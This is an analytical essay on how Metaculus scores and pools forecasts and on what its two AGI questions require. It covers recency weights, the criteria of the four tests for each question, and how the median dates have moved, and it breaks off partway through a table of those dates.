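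Outside tournaments, users win medals. The top 1% of users on a leaderboard get gold, the next 1% silver and the next 3% bronze. One leaderboard adds up baseline scores, which favours people who answer many questions. Another averages peer scores, which suits specialists. When Metaculus first tried a plain average, the winners were people who had got lucky on fewer than five questions. Metaculus now divides the sum of a user's peer scores by their total coverage, and counts any coverage below 30 questions as 30. Someone who averages +40 on five fully covered questions gets 200/30, or about +7. There are also medals for writing questions and for comments. The comment medals give people some reason to share what they know.

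### Forecasting a date decades away

All of these rewards are much weaker on long questions. The question people most often quote for AGI, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, opened on 23 August 2020 and is scheduled to close on 24 December 2199. Nobody gets a score before it resolves. If it resolves in mid-2032, the median forecast as of August 2025, only about 12 of the 179 years will have passed, and the usual rule would count the other 93% of the period as zeros. The highest baseline score Metaculus allows on a date question is +183, so someone who held the best possible forecast from the first day would score about +12, slightly below the site's average baseline score of +13 as of November 2023.

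Forecasters gain even less from keeping a forecast up to date. A month is about 1/2,150 of the scheduled period, so an update that improved someone's score by 50 points for a month would add about 0.02 points to their final score.

Accuracy medals can also be slow to reward forecasts on long-term questions. Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* assigns each question to a period that includes its scheduled closing date, even if the question resolves early. This prevents people who predict yes on everything from scoring well just because some questions resolve yes years before others resolve no. But read literally, it also means that the General AI question can't count towards an accuracy medal before the end of 2199. By contrast, the person who wrote a popular long-term question can earn credit towards a medal every year.

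A proper score multiplied by a small number is still proper, so none of this gives people a reason to enter a date they don't believe, but it gives them very little reason to work hard on the forecast. Forecasters who expect to lose interest in their score do have a reason to enter a forecast they don't believe. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked user of another site, CSET-Foretell, on a question about whether the American government would sue a big technology company. He noted that a yes would earn him a lot of points, while a no would probably take five years to resolve, by which time he wouldn't care.

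On an AGI question, the same attitude would push forecasts towards early dates. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2032 and cares half as much about their score after that. They do best by their own standards if they halve the weight of the later 60% and enter 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or 57%, for the earlier period. With so few points at stake, though, probably not many people make this calculation.

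People do forecast AGI carefully for other reasons. They can earn a reputation through their forecasts and comments, and a good comment can count towards a medal in the same year. Many are interested in the question or want a good estimate for their own plans. They can also practise on shorter questions, such as the one about the year's best ARC-AGI-2 score, and get feedback within months. But someone who predicts benchmark scores well may still be wrong about how much benchmark progress AGI requires.

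Several proposals would reward forecasters sooner. In a prediction market, as Astral Codex Ten pointed out, a trader can profit long before the event by buying a share at 50 cents and selling it at 80 when others come to agree. Metaculus users have nothing to sell, but a site could imitate this by scoring them at intervals. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a forecasting system aimed at the middle of the century, recommends such interim scoring because people discount distant rewards. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a prize paid in 2050 is worth about a tenth of its face value today. Interim scoring needs something to compare forecasts with before the outcome is known. If that is the crowd's later forecast, people will try to predict the crowd, which is fine only if the crowd moves towards the truth.

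Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, has the same weakness in principle. It rewards forecasters for how close they come to another group's forecasts, so no one has to wait for the outcome. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, describes an experiment in which Karger and colleagues randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, ordinary proper scoring or no scoring. Those under reciprocal scoring were significantly more accurate than those without a score. They were about as accurate as those under proper scoring, spent as much time and consulted as many sources. According to the review, however, the set-up was closer to scoring against a good stand-in for the truth than to pure reciprocal scoring. It is not obvious who could provide that stand-in for AGI dates.

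Astral Codex Ten suggested a simpler approach, which is to find people who are good at short-term questions and ask them the long-term ones, unpaid or for a flat fee. Metaculus already has the track records needed to find them. Like most expert advice, a forecast can be informative even if nobody ever scores it. However, in the experiment by Karger and colleagues, people without a score did worse, presumably because they tried less hard. Effort may matter less for AGI questions, where an extra hour of research is unlikely to settle much, but it probably still matters somewhat.

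## How many forecasts become one number

Metaculus combines forecasts into a community prediction without considering who made them or the forecasters' past scores. It gives newer forecasts more weight, so the community prediction depends on the order in which people forecast as well as on the numbers they entered.

### The recency weights

According to its FAQ, Metaculus takes each user's latest forecast, numbers these forecasts from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest, and gives each a weight proportional to e^√n, where e is about 2.718. It has used this formula since at least 2021. With four users, the weights are 2.72, 4.11, 5.65 and 7.39, so the newest forecast has 37% of the total weight and the oldest has 14%.

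On a yes/no question, the site takes the weighted median by sorting the forecasts from lowest to highest and going up the list until it has passed half of the weight. Suppose four users enter 30%, 40%, 60% and 80%, in that order. The first two have 34% of the weight and the third brings the total to 63%, so the community prediction is 60%. If the same forecasts arrive in the opposite order, it is 40%. An ordinary median would be 50% either way. The order can affect the result only when there are at least four forecasters. With two, the example in the FAQ uses the midpoint. With three, nobody holds half of the weight, so the result is always the middle forecast.

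Weighted and unweighted medians can also differ noticeably on real questions. In an example from MetaculR, a software package for working with Metaculus data, the weighted median was 72% and the unweighted median was 78%.

As a question attracts more forecasters, the weight becomes concentrated in a smaller fraction of them. Metaculus doesn't publish the figures below, which follow from the formula by arithmetic:

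| Forecasters in the pool | Share of the newest forecast | Newest forecasts that hold about half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | 2 |
| 100 | 5.4% | 12 |
| 755 | 1.9% | 36 |
| 1,900 | 1.2% | 59 |

On a question with 1,900 forecasters, about as many as the most popular AGI question has, the newest 190 or so forecasts carry 90% of the weight, and the oldest 1,000 together carry less than 0.001%. Today's figure therefore depends on far fewer opinions than the number of forecasters suggests.

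The effective sample size, a standard statistical measure, is the number of equally weighted forecasters whose average would be about as noisy as the weighted average, if their errors were independent. It equals the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 1,900 forecasters it comes to about 170. It grows roughly as four times the square root of the number of forecasters, so doubling it takes four times as many people.

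Metaculus wants the community prediction to respond to big changes in opinion without letting a few people control it. With these weights, on a question with N forecasters, about √N people have to enter or update a forecast to change the community prediction substantially. For 1,900 forecasters, that is 44 people, who would together hold about 40% of the weight.

On the ARC-AGI-2 question, for example, the median rose by about five points while only 31 people joined. If none of the earlier forecasters had updated their forecasts, those 31 would have been 4% of the crowd but had about 45% of the weight.

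Metaculus calls the community prediction "time-weighted", but the formula weights forecasts by their order, not their dates. A forecast from two years ago can still have the highest weight if nobody has entered one since. On the day of a big AI announcement, sixty newer forecasts could lower the weight of a morning forecast by the evening.

### Pooling dates

Date questions need a different method because each forecaster enters a whole probability distribution. For each date, the site uses the same weights to average the probabilities that forecasters give to the event happening by then. These averages form the community distribution, and the site displays its median.

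That average can give quite a different result from the median used on a yes/no question. Suppose three forecasters have equal weight. One gives a 90% chance that AGI will arrive before 2035, and the others give 40% and 35%. The average is 55%, so the pooled median date falls before 2035, even though two of the three think a later date is more likely. If Metaculus asked the same people a yes/no question about arrival before 2035, the community prediction would be the median, 40%. Readers who compare a date question with a yes/no question on the same subject could mistake this difference for a contradiction or a change of mind.

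Extreme forecasts also have more influence on date questions. If the first forecaster went from 90% to 99%, the average would rise to 58%, while the median would stay at 40%. Each forecaster's weight still limits their influence. On a date question with 1,900 forecasters, the newest one can change the pooled chance of AGI by a given year by at most 1.2 percentage points. Sixty like-minded people forecasting in a row can change it by up to 50 points.

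### Old forecasts

When a user withdraws a forecast, the community prediction can move even if nobody has changed their mind. In Metaculus's example, Alex gives an event 80%, Bailey gives it 60% and Cedar gives it 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it falls to 50%.

By default, Metaculus also withdraws a forecast automatically after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user updates or confirms it. For a question open for a year, that is about five weeks. The site sends a reminder first, and users can choose a different percentage. This limits the damage from people who forecast once for a contest and never return.

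Removing forecasts after 10 percent of a question's lifetime does little to clear old ones from the General AI question, which is scheduled to stay open for 179 years. A forecast that someone enters in 2026 and then forgets could stay in the pool for nearly 18 years, until 2044, about a decade after the crowd's median date for AGI. The recency weights do more to limit its influence, because they make it count for almost nothing once enough other people have forecast after it.

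That works only if the people who update their forecasts are a fair sample of those who still have an opinion. Two forecasters might read about the same new AI model. One is impressed and enters an earlier date, which gains weight because it is new. The other decides that the news changes nothing and leaves their forecast alone. The second forecaster's judgement is just as recent, but their forecast loses weight. The rule could therefore make the crowd overreact to news, and it may have contributed to some of the sudden shifts in the AGI dates.

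Metaculus has a partial remedy, a button that lets users re-enter their existing forecast with a new date. Metaculus explained in *Now you can reaffirm your predictions* that this had no effect on individual scores but should make the pooled forecast more accurate. Automatic withdrawal has since given users a reason of their own to press the button, because they earn no score between a forecast's lapse and its renewal, though this reason hardly applies to a question with an 18-year limit.

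If the 1,900 includes people whose forecasts have lapsed, even fewer opinions are behind the figure, though the drop is less than proportional. If only a quarter of them still had an active forecast, the newest 28 or so forecasts would hold half the weight, compared with 59 if all 1,900 did.

### Forecasting with the answer on display

Metaculus hides the community prediction for an initial period, after which forecasters normally see it when they enter their own. On a date question, the site lists the community's median and quartiles in the same table as the user's. Users can turn the display off in their settings.

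Seeing a number can pull a person's own estimate towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The hidden period protects only the earliest forecasts from this, and the recency weights later push those forecasts towards zero. On a question that opened in 2020, nearly everyone whose forecast carries much weight today could see the crowd's figure when they made it.

Moving towards the crowd can be reasonable. Someone who knows little about a subject should probably take a well-informed median seriously, and even an expert can learn from it. But later visitors can't tell a forecaster who reached 60% independently from one who saw 60% and agreed, so they may treat growing agreement as new evidence when part of it comes from forecasters following the crowd.

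Copying also makes a median slower to move. Suppose the people who entered the displayed 60% hold half the weight, and the rest is split evenly above and below. New forecasters who all think the chance is higher would then need a third of the total weight to move the median. With 1,900 forecasters, that is about 35 people.

Anchoring keeps the figure where it is, while the recency weights let a few people with strong new opinions move it quickly. It is hard to say which effect has been stronger on the AGI questions, because nobody knows what the forecasters would have entered without seeing the figure. Metaculus could find out by hiding it from a random half of its users on some questions and comparing the two groups' forecasts.

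### Crowd size and accuracy

A forecaster's influence on the community prediction falls as others join. *Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus* measured how much each forecast changed the community prediction's accuracy, using the Brier score. This is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always gets 0.25. The most helpful forecast improved the community's score by 0.44, and the most harmful one worsened it by 0.52. Changes this large are possible when a question has few forecasters. One forecaster among ten will probably move the community prediction quite a bit, while one among several hundred will probably move it much less.

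In a large crowd, one careless person has little effect on the combined forecast. Whether a larger crowd is much more accurate depends on how similar the forecasters' mistakes are. If everyone's errors have the same variance σ² and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the variance of their average is σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N), where N is the number of forecasters. If ρ is 0.3, going from 10 forecasters to 100 reduces the typical error by about 9%, and going from 100 to 1,900 reduces it by only about 1%. However large the crowd, its typical error can't fall below about 55% of a single forecaster's.

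This model is simplified and the 0.3 is invented, but it suggests that the small effective crowd is less of a problem than it seems. An average over 170 people is almost as free of random noise as one over 1,900. Who the recent forecasters are, and whether they share the same assumptions, matters more. Metaculus expects the wisdom of the crowd to work provided that the whole group isn't biased in the same way.

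The effect of crowd size is hard to test on real questions because popular questions differ from obscure ones in other ways. A question with constant news will attract more people and more updates, and it may also be harder to forecast. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found that the crowd was less accurate on questions where its forecast moved more in total, with a correlation of about 0.26 between movement and the Brier score. Uncertain questions probably led to both the updates and the errors, and a simple comparison of busy and quiet questions would have the same problem.

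The evidence for recency weights is stronger. On about 850 resolved yes/no questions, half of which had 78 forecasters or fewer, pooled forecasts were more accurate with these weights than without them. That makes sense for questions that resolve within months or a few years, because recent forecasters have seen more of the relevant evidence. On a question about AGI, last week's news may add very little to what forecasters knew last year, so recency probably matters less.

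### Weighting by past record

In June 2017 Metaculus introduced a second pooled figure, the Metaculus Prediction, which, unlike the first, took account of who was forecasting. A statistical model used people's past forecasts to correct their habitual errors and give more weight to those with better records. Metaculus said the system also "extremises" forecasts, meaning it pushes the pooled probability away from 50%.

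Extremising makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two people each find separate evidence that would justify 70%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they justify odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%. Averaging the two forecasts would give only 70%. But if both people had read the same article, 70% would be right, and extremising would make the forecast worse. Forecasters who can see one another's forecasts are more like the two people who read the same article.

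The size of the correction also matters. In the MetaculR example, one standard method turns a pooled forecast of 73% into 85%. You can always find a correction that would have improved an imperfectly calibrated set of past forecasts, but it is much harder to know whether it will improve the next set. By one measure, the Metaculus crowd was 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% underconfident in the next period, so a correction fitted to the early years would have been too large for the later ones.

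The Metaculus Prediction had better Brier scores than the community prediction, though its lead varied a lot. The first row below comes from Metaculus and the second from *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*. The other rows compare the two predictions at fixed times before yes/no questions resolved.

| Forecasts compared | Metaculus Prediction | Community prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that resolved in 2021 | 0.107 | 0.108 |
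| All questions, over their whole lifetime | 0.122 | 0.127 |
| One month before resolution (1,463 questions) | 0.106 | 0.112 |
| One year before resolution (334 questions) | 0.111 | 0.145 |
| Three years before resolution (57 questions) | 0.104 | 0.133 |

The gap for 2021 is tiny, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 67.3% rather than 67.1% every time. A year before resolution, the equivalent is 67% rather than 62%, a useful improvement. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* also notes that the difference could be significant in particular categories, including AI.

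This pattern gives some reason to think that weighting by record helps most on distant questions, where the crowd contains more old and careless forecasts. But 57 questions is a small sample, and three years is short compared with the range of the AGI forecasts. The sample also includes only resolved questions, which leaves out the long-running ones that are still open.

Metaculus retired the system in November 2024, but its past values are still available in a tool called the Aggregation Explorer. The company gives no reason in its FAQ, though there are some obvious possible reasons. The model was much harder to explain and maintain than a median, and it had barely beaten one in 2021. It was also of limited use to readers because Metaculus hid its output until a question closed, which for the General AI question could have been as late as 2199.

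A more general argument for simple pooling is that elaborate weights often do no better than equal ones, even when some forecasters are more skilled. Statisticians call this the forecast combination puzzle. The weights have to be estimated from limited records, and a few lucky results can make an ordinary forecaster look excellent. Errors in the weights can cancel out the benefit of using them.

Critics of equal weighting reply that it wastes the knowledge of the best-informed people. *Metaculus and medians* quotes a user who was confident that the cryptocurrency Tether wouldn't collapse in 2021 and complained that he couldn't give this forecast more weight. Somebody "bullshitting on a topic", he wrote, counted as much as an expert on it. A median makes this worse in one respect, because if it is 40%, moving one forecast from 30% to 1% doesn't change it. The same property protects the median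 from people who enter absurd numbers. If users could give their own forecasts more weight, confident users would gain influence as well as knowledgeable ones.

A site can also pool a smaller, carefully chosen group of forecasters. One commenter on *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* said the real choice was between five very good forecasters at $200 an hour and 200 anonymous volunteers who work for almost nothing. He didn't know which was the better use of a fixed budget and had never seen good data on it.

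For yes/no questions that resolve within a few years, weighting forecasters by their track record probably gives a modest improvement. The argument is weaker for AGI dates, because skill at short-term questions may not carry over. Equal weighting at least avoids assuming that it does. Recency weights are harder to defend for AGI dates, since they give most of the influence to the most recent forecasters, with no evidence that these people know more. Metaculus's software can also pool forecasts without recency weights. Showing that version beside the usual one would let readers see how much an AGI date depends on the latest forecasts.

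## What the two AGI questions ask

The Metaculus dates people quote for AGI usually come from one of two questions. The weak AGI question opened in January 2020 and is about the first "weakly general" AI system. The General AI question opened that August and is about the first "general" one. Each uses a list of four tests rather than a definition of intelligence, and an AI system counts if it can pass all four.

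The weak question's tests in the table come from its original text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The General AI question's tests come from *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money market on Manifold that copies the Metaculus criteria.

| Weak AGI question | General AI question |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
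| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on exam questions collected by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS coding set, with one attempt at each |
| Learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari |

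Metaculus listed both questions as open on 26 October 2026, with median dates in September 2027 and November 2030. There seem to be no reports of either resolving since then.

Because one system has to pass all four tests, the date depends on the test that takes longest to pass. Suppose each test has an 80% chance of being passed by a certain year. If the four are independent, the chance that all have been passed by then is 0.8⁴, or 41%. In practice, progress on one test usually comes with progress on others, so the true figure would be between 41% and 80%. A forecaster who is sure about three of the tests should still give a late date if the fourth looks far off.

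### The weak question's tests

In 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, claimed that only the video game test was left. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), he cited the researcher Stefan Schubert in a post on 10 March and credited three OpenAI models with passing the other tests: GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT. Blockchain.News also reported that he had made a similar point on 14 February. The outlet cautioned that these were social media claims that nobody had reviewed or audited. Some of the claims are better supported than others.

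In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest of this kind. No program ever won its silver medal, which was for fooling the judges in a text conversation. The contest has since ended, but Metaculus only requires a test of the same type.

The best evidence for GPT-4.5 comes from a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, in which judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program. They took GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular character, and 36% of the time when it had only basic instructions. This is a strong result, but five minutes is short, and most of the judges had no special knowledge of how to catch a chatbot. A program with this record might not "reliably" pass in front of judges who had more time and knew what to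 look for.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), an essay on LessWrong, argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who notices something odd can follow it up, whereas an exam's questions are fixed. Someone who has used chatbots every day for three years is also probably better at spotting one than the Loebner judges were.

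Companies generally train their assistants to say that they are AI, and an assistant that always says so would fail every Turing test, however well it could imitate a person. The criteria require a system to be "able" to pass, which suggests that ability is what counts. But someone has to demonstrate that ability, and outsiders can't if the only version they can use won't pose as human. The company could test a version with different training, but others could then question whether it was the same system that had passed the other three tests.

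Mollick's claim looks weakest on the Winograd test. A Winograd problem is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The reader must work out whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase, and changing "big" to "small" reverses the answer. GPT-3 got close to 90% on the original set of a few hundred problems. But Metaculus requires a more robust set and gives the example of WinoGrande, a much larger collection whose makers removed problems that a program could solve from word associations alone. GPT-3 scored under 80% on WinoGrande, and OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023. Newer models have very probably passed 90%, but developers have little reason to publish results on such an old test.

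The SAT is an American university entrance exam, and a score of 600 put a student at the 75th percentile in mathematics in 2016. OpenAI reported a score well above that for GPT-4, so the threshold is no longer an obstacle. The remaining difficulty is that the question's original text requires the system's training data to include fewer than ten SAT exams. Metaculus presumably wanted to see whether a system had learned mathematics rather than memorised the exam, and it allowed training on other kinds of mathematics problems.

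Today's language models learn from web pages that almost certainly include more than ten SAT exams. A strict reading of the limit would disqualify nearly all of these models, including ones that can solve research problems. Outsiders also couldn't check whether a model met the limit, because companies rarely publish their training data. A newly written exam would be a better safeguard against memorisation, but the criteria require one from about 2015 to 2020, and those exams have had years to spread online.

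The video game test is harder to dismiss. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground maze full of traps and must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. The game is very difficult for programs that learn by trial and error, because at first they get no sign that they are doing anything right. DeepMind's 2015 program did well at many Atari games but scored no points at this one. Blockchain.News suggests that the missing game might be Breakout or Space Invaders, which would make the last test look much easier than it is.

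Metaculus users had already forecast this achievement separately in *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017). When forecasting closed in August 2018, the estimate from 90 forecasters was June 2019. Specialised programs became good at the game around then, but after far more practice than the 100 hours in the weak AGI question.

General-purpose models have been tested on games more recently. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes a trial of Operator, an OpenAI system that uses a computer through its screen. Operator had trouble with spatial relationships and contrasting colours, both of which matter in a maze. In September 2026, however, GPT-6 Astra completed Portal, a puzzle game set in three-dimensional rooms. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, an enthusiast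 called CozyBlaze connected the model to the game, which stayed paused during the model's reasoning.

The Portal run would not have met the Atari conditions even if the game had been the right one. Astra received the player's position as well as screenshots, while Metaculus allows only what is on the screen. The pauses may be acceptable, since the limit is the "equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play. The run was within that limit either way, at about 24 hours with the pauses and roughly two hours of video without them. CozyBlaze said the run shouldn't count as a benchmark. Still, a model that can finish Portal might well get through Montezuma's Revenge with the same kind of connection. It may even have read descriptions of the maze in training, which the criteria don't rule out because they restrict training data only for the SAT.

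Finally, one "unified" system must pass every test. For example, Metaculus says the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or report its progress and name objects while it plays. This condition is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs put together just to pass the tests. One trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on no because of this condition and the Atari game.

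Mollick's list names three different models, so it alone doesn't show that any single system has passed three tests. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* goes further and treats the question as resolved "in spirit" since 2020, citing the language model GPT-3 and Agent57, a DeepMind program that plays Atari games. Neither could do the other's task, so the condition rules out counting them together. The objection matters less for Mollick's three models, because new models usually keep the abilities of older ones, and a single recent model could probably pass all three tests if someone ran them.

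Some systems would be hard to classify. A language model might run a separate game-playing program and describe its progress. This would match Metaculus's example of a unified system but still rely on a specialised part. The case for counting the system would be stronger if the language model had written the game-playing program itself, though the criteria don't cover this.

### The General AI question's tests

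The General AI question has a much stricter Turing test, which lasts two hours and lets participants send images and audio files as well as text. The judges must ask difficult questions that favour humans and try to unmask the machine. A machine needs to pass only once, provided Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed. Nobody seems to have staged such a test with a recent model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assesses GPT-6 Astra against tests that researchers have proposed over the years, but for Turing's original test it has evidence only from earlier GPT models.

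The robot test requires a system, given suitable arms and written instructions, to assemble a model of the Ferrari 312 T4, a Formula One car of the late 1970s, or an equivalent model. This tests whether the system can follow long instructions and handle small parts without help. No one seems to have demonstrated this publicly, and robotics companies have more reason to show customers other tasks, such as packing boxes or folding laundry. Metaculus would accept a "sufficiently similar" task, but folding laundry probably isn't similar enough, because it doesn't involve fitting many small parts together in the right order.

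Because of this test, the General AI question could stay open even after a system exists that many people would call AGI. Such a system might do any desk job, from accounting to software design, but be unable to control a robot well enough to build the model car. Its effects on the economy could still be enormous. GPT-6 Astra isn't that system, since OpenAI reports that it scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary software. The date the question resolves depends partly on robotics, and the gap between office work and model cars could easily last for years, or could be short if a system that good at desk work speeds up the design of robots.

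The knowledge test uses multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics. Leading models have averaged above 90% on it since about 2024. The minimum of 75% in every subject may be harder to reach because some subjects, most notably virology, have many questions with mistakes in the answer key, so a system can lose marks for correct answers. The criteria also describe the four tests as ones that at least some humans could complete, which is doubtful for this test. A panel of specialists might average 90% if each answered in their own field, but it is hard to imagine one person doing so across all 57.

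APPS is a set of programming problems in three levels of difficulty, and the question uses the middle one. Under strict accuracy, a program gets credit only if it passes every check for its problem. "Top-1" means that the system submits one answer, whereas top-k scoring would let it produce several and keep the best. It is unclear whether any system has reached 90%, because developers now prefer newer tests, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which OpenAI reports 57.9% for Astra. Given what current models can do, they may well be able to reach 90% on APPS, but someone will have to run the test to resolve the question.

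### Who decides, and on what evidence

The weak AGI question can resolve through a public demonstration or through a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria. If people dispute whether it does, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses in good faith decide by majority vote. On the General AI question, a special committee can decide by a similar vote that a system qualifies, even if nobody has demonstrated it and its developers have made no claim.

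This provision is useful when a test is too dull or too expensive for anyone to run. If robots were assembling car engines unaided in factories, a committee could reasonably conclude that one could build the model Ferrari. The weak question has no such provision, because its vote requires a dispute about a particular system. Letting one person choose the other two voters is a thin safeguard for a question that so many people quote, even though he must choose them in good faith.

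In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither of them gave a definition or a test. Huang's statement couldn't resolve either question because Nvidia didn't develop the model. OpenAI did, but Brockman would have had to claim specifically that Astra could pass the four tests, not only that AGI had arrived.

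OpenAI could make the specific claim whenever it believed it was true, and Metaculus would then decide whether the claim was credible. Companies have good commercial reasons to announce AGI but very few to announce that a model can play a video game from 1984, so developers may often announce AGI without making the specific claim.

The resolution date can also be unclear. Both questions resolve to the day when the public could first read or hear about the system and its capabilities, even if the judgement comes later. If somebody shows in 2028 that a model from September 2026 can pass all four of the weak question's tests, the answer could be September 2026. But if the original announcement didn't mention mazes or pronouns, it is debatable whether it described the relevant capabilities, and the answer might be 2028 instead.

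On 26 October 2026, the forecast for the weak question put a quarter of its probability on dates before 23 September, presumably in part because some forecasters think an existing model already qualifies.

### Changes to the wording

Metaculus' weak AGI question originally asked when the first "Artificial General Intelligence system" would arrive, without "weakly" in the title. Metaculus conceded in the text that the question's tests set a somewhat lower bar than another of its questions, about machines matching humans in an adversarial test. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023), Lifeboat Foundation's repost of the question, shows that the new title was in use by January 2023. The web address of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* suggests that the General AI question started as a "stronger operationalization" of the same idea.

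The new title is better, since a system could pass the four weak tests and still be unable to do most jobs. But people had already been forecasting for some time under a title about AGI. Anyone who relied on that title may have entered a date for something much more capable than the criteria describe, and that date is still part of the question's history.

Metaculus has also changed the threshold on the General AI question's knowledge test since Manifold copied the criteria. This probably doesn't affect the predicted date much, because the robot and two-hour conversation requirements are further from being met. But changing a threshold is in principle more serious than changing a title, because people who forecast before and after the change were answering slightly different questions, and their answers appear on the same graph.

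Metaculus also changed the closing date of the General AI question, which was 24 December 2199 in August 2025 but 2080 by early 2026. The change doesn't affect what counts as AGI, but it makes old forecasts lapse after about six years instead of nearly 18. It also raises the best possible baseline score from about +12 to about +36 if the question resolves in mid-2032.

### Whether the tests capture AGI

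Critics complain that the two questions are about a few odd tasks and not about AGI. The complaint is persuasive for the weak question, because pronouns, school mathematics, small talk and an old video game have little to do with whether a machine could run a company or do scientific research. The General AI question comes closer, but people doubt it too. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a market on whether the system that resolves the General AI question will deserve the name. The market's creator worried that a rigid model that couldn't develop new abilities for itself might still pass. The market stood at 76% for "too weak", though only a handful of people had traded on it.

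Others think the bar is too high. A passage in software designer Andy Matuschak's online notes calls GPT-4 a "weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it did at least as well as a typical educated teenager on short intellectual tasks. On that view, AGI arrived in 2023, although Metaculus still requires an Atari score.

Defenders of the tests reply that combining such different tasks is what makes them a test of generality. A program built for any one of them would be narrow, but a single system that can hold a conversation, solve problems on paper and learn an unfamiliar game probably has abilities that extend to many other tasks. This argument was more persuasive in 2020 than it is now. Developers have since made single models that are very good at some tasks and surprisingly poor at others, so passing all four tests is weaker evidence that a system can do other tasks.

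A better reply is that any checkable test will leave something out. AGI Society says there is still no generally accepted test for AGI, after decades of proposals that include making coffee in a stranger's kitchen and passing a university course. Relying on opinion is no easier. Manifold's market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 depended on whether industry experts agreed that it had arrived, and one user refused to bet because he thought such experts were biased. Brockman's and Huang's remarks suggest his concern was reasonable.

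That reply justifies having criteria, but not these particular ones. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, proposed ten tasks and counted success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Under a rule like that, one task that nobody stages can't delay the answer. If AI had an independent 80% chance of passing each task by a given year, it would have a 68% chance of passing at least eight out of ten, compared with 41% for four out of four. Metaculus could have required any three of its four tests, which would have made the date depend much less on the model-car test.

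It also matters whether forecasters read the criteria, and nobody seems to know how many do. If half are forecasting the four tests and half their own idea of AGI, the pooled date isn't a good forecast of either. The people who left the roughly 680 comments on the weak question have presumably read its rules, but they may not be typical of its 1,800 forecasters.

People had cited Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studies AI progress, for an earlier definition of AGI. After that definition came to seem out of date, he wrote a new Metaculus question that relies only on a Turing test. The test must be long, and the judges must be AI experts who seriously try to identify the machine. It can use any format or medium that lets the participants communicate in ordinary language.

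In Barnett's design, the judges choose the questions on the day. This is its advantage over a published exam, which developers can tune a model to, deliberately or not. In two hours, an expert could set a legal problem, ask for a computer program, and invent a game and teach the rules. The test therefore covers far more than small talk, and it doesn't require a robot.

It is still a test of imitation, so an extremely useful system could fail because it answers too quickly or knows too much. One trained to admit that it is an AI would fail immediately. Judges may also identify a system by a habit of phrasing that has nothing to do with intelligence. Even so, the definition has spread beyond Metaculus. The large AGI clock on Manifold's AI page is based on the market *AGI When?*, which refers traders to Barnett's question for its proposed criteria. It also refers them to the terms of a bet on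 the Turing test between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.

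## How the AGI dates moved, and the sharp fall of 2022 and 2023

In early April 2022, the median date was about 2042 on the weak AGI question and 2057 on the General AI question. About a year later, the medians had fallen to January 2026 and October 2031. Both have since moved later and then earlier again, but by much less.

The early figures in the table below come mostly from people who recorded them at the time. The most useful records are Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) and the comments under it, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), and New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022), whose author kept checking the weak question that year. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* is the source for spring 2023 and for where both dates stood a year earlier.

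The figures from late 2024 onwards come from stored copies of Metaculus's pages. Some copies are undated, but a question's total number of forecasters normally only grows, so a copy with a lower count should be older.

| When | Weak AGI median | Years away | General AI median | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | 30 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 2032 | 12 | – | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | 26 | – | – |
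| Early April 2022 | about 2042 | 20 | mid-2057 | 35 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | 14 | – | – |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | 11 | – | – |
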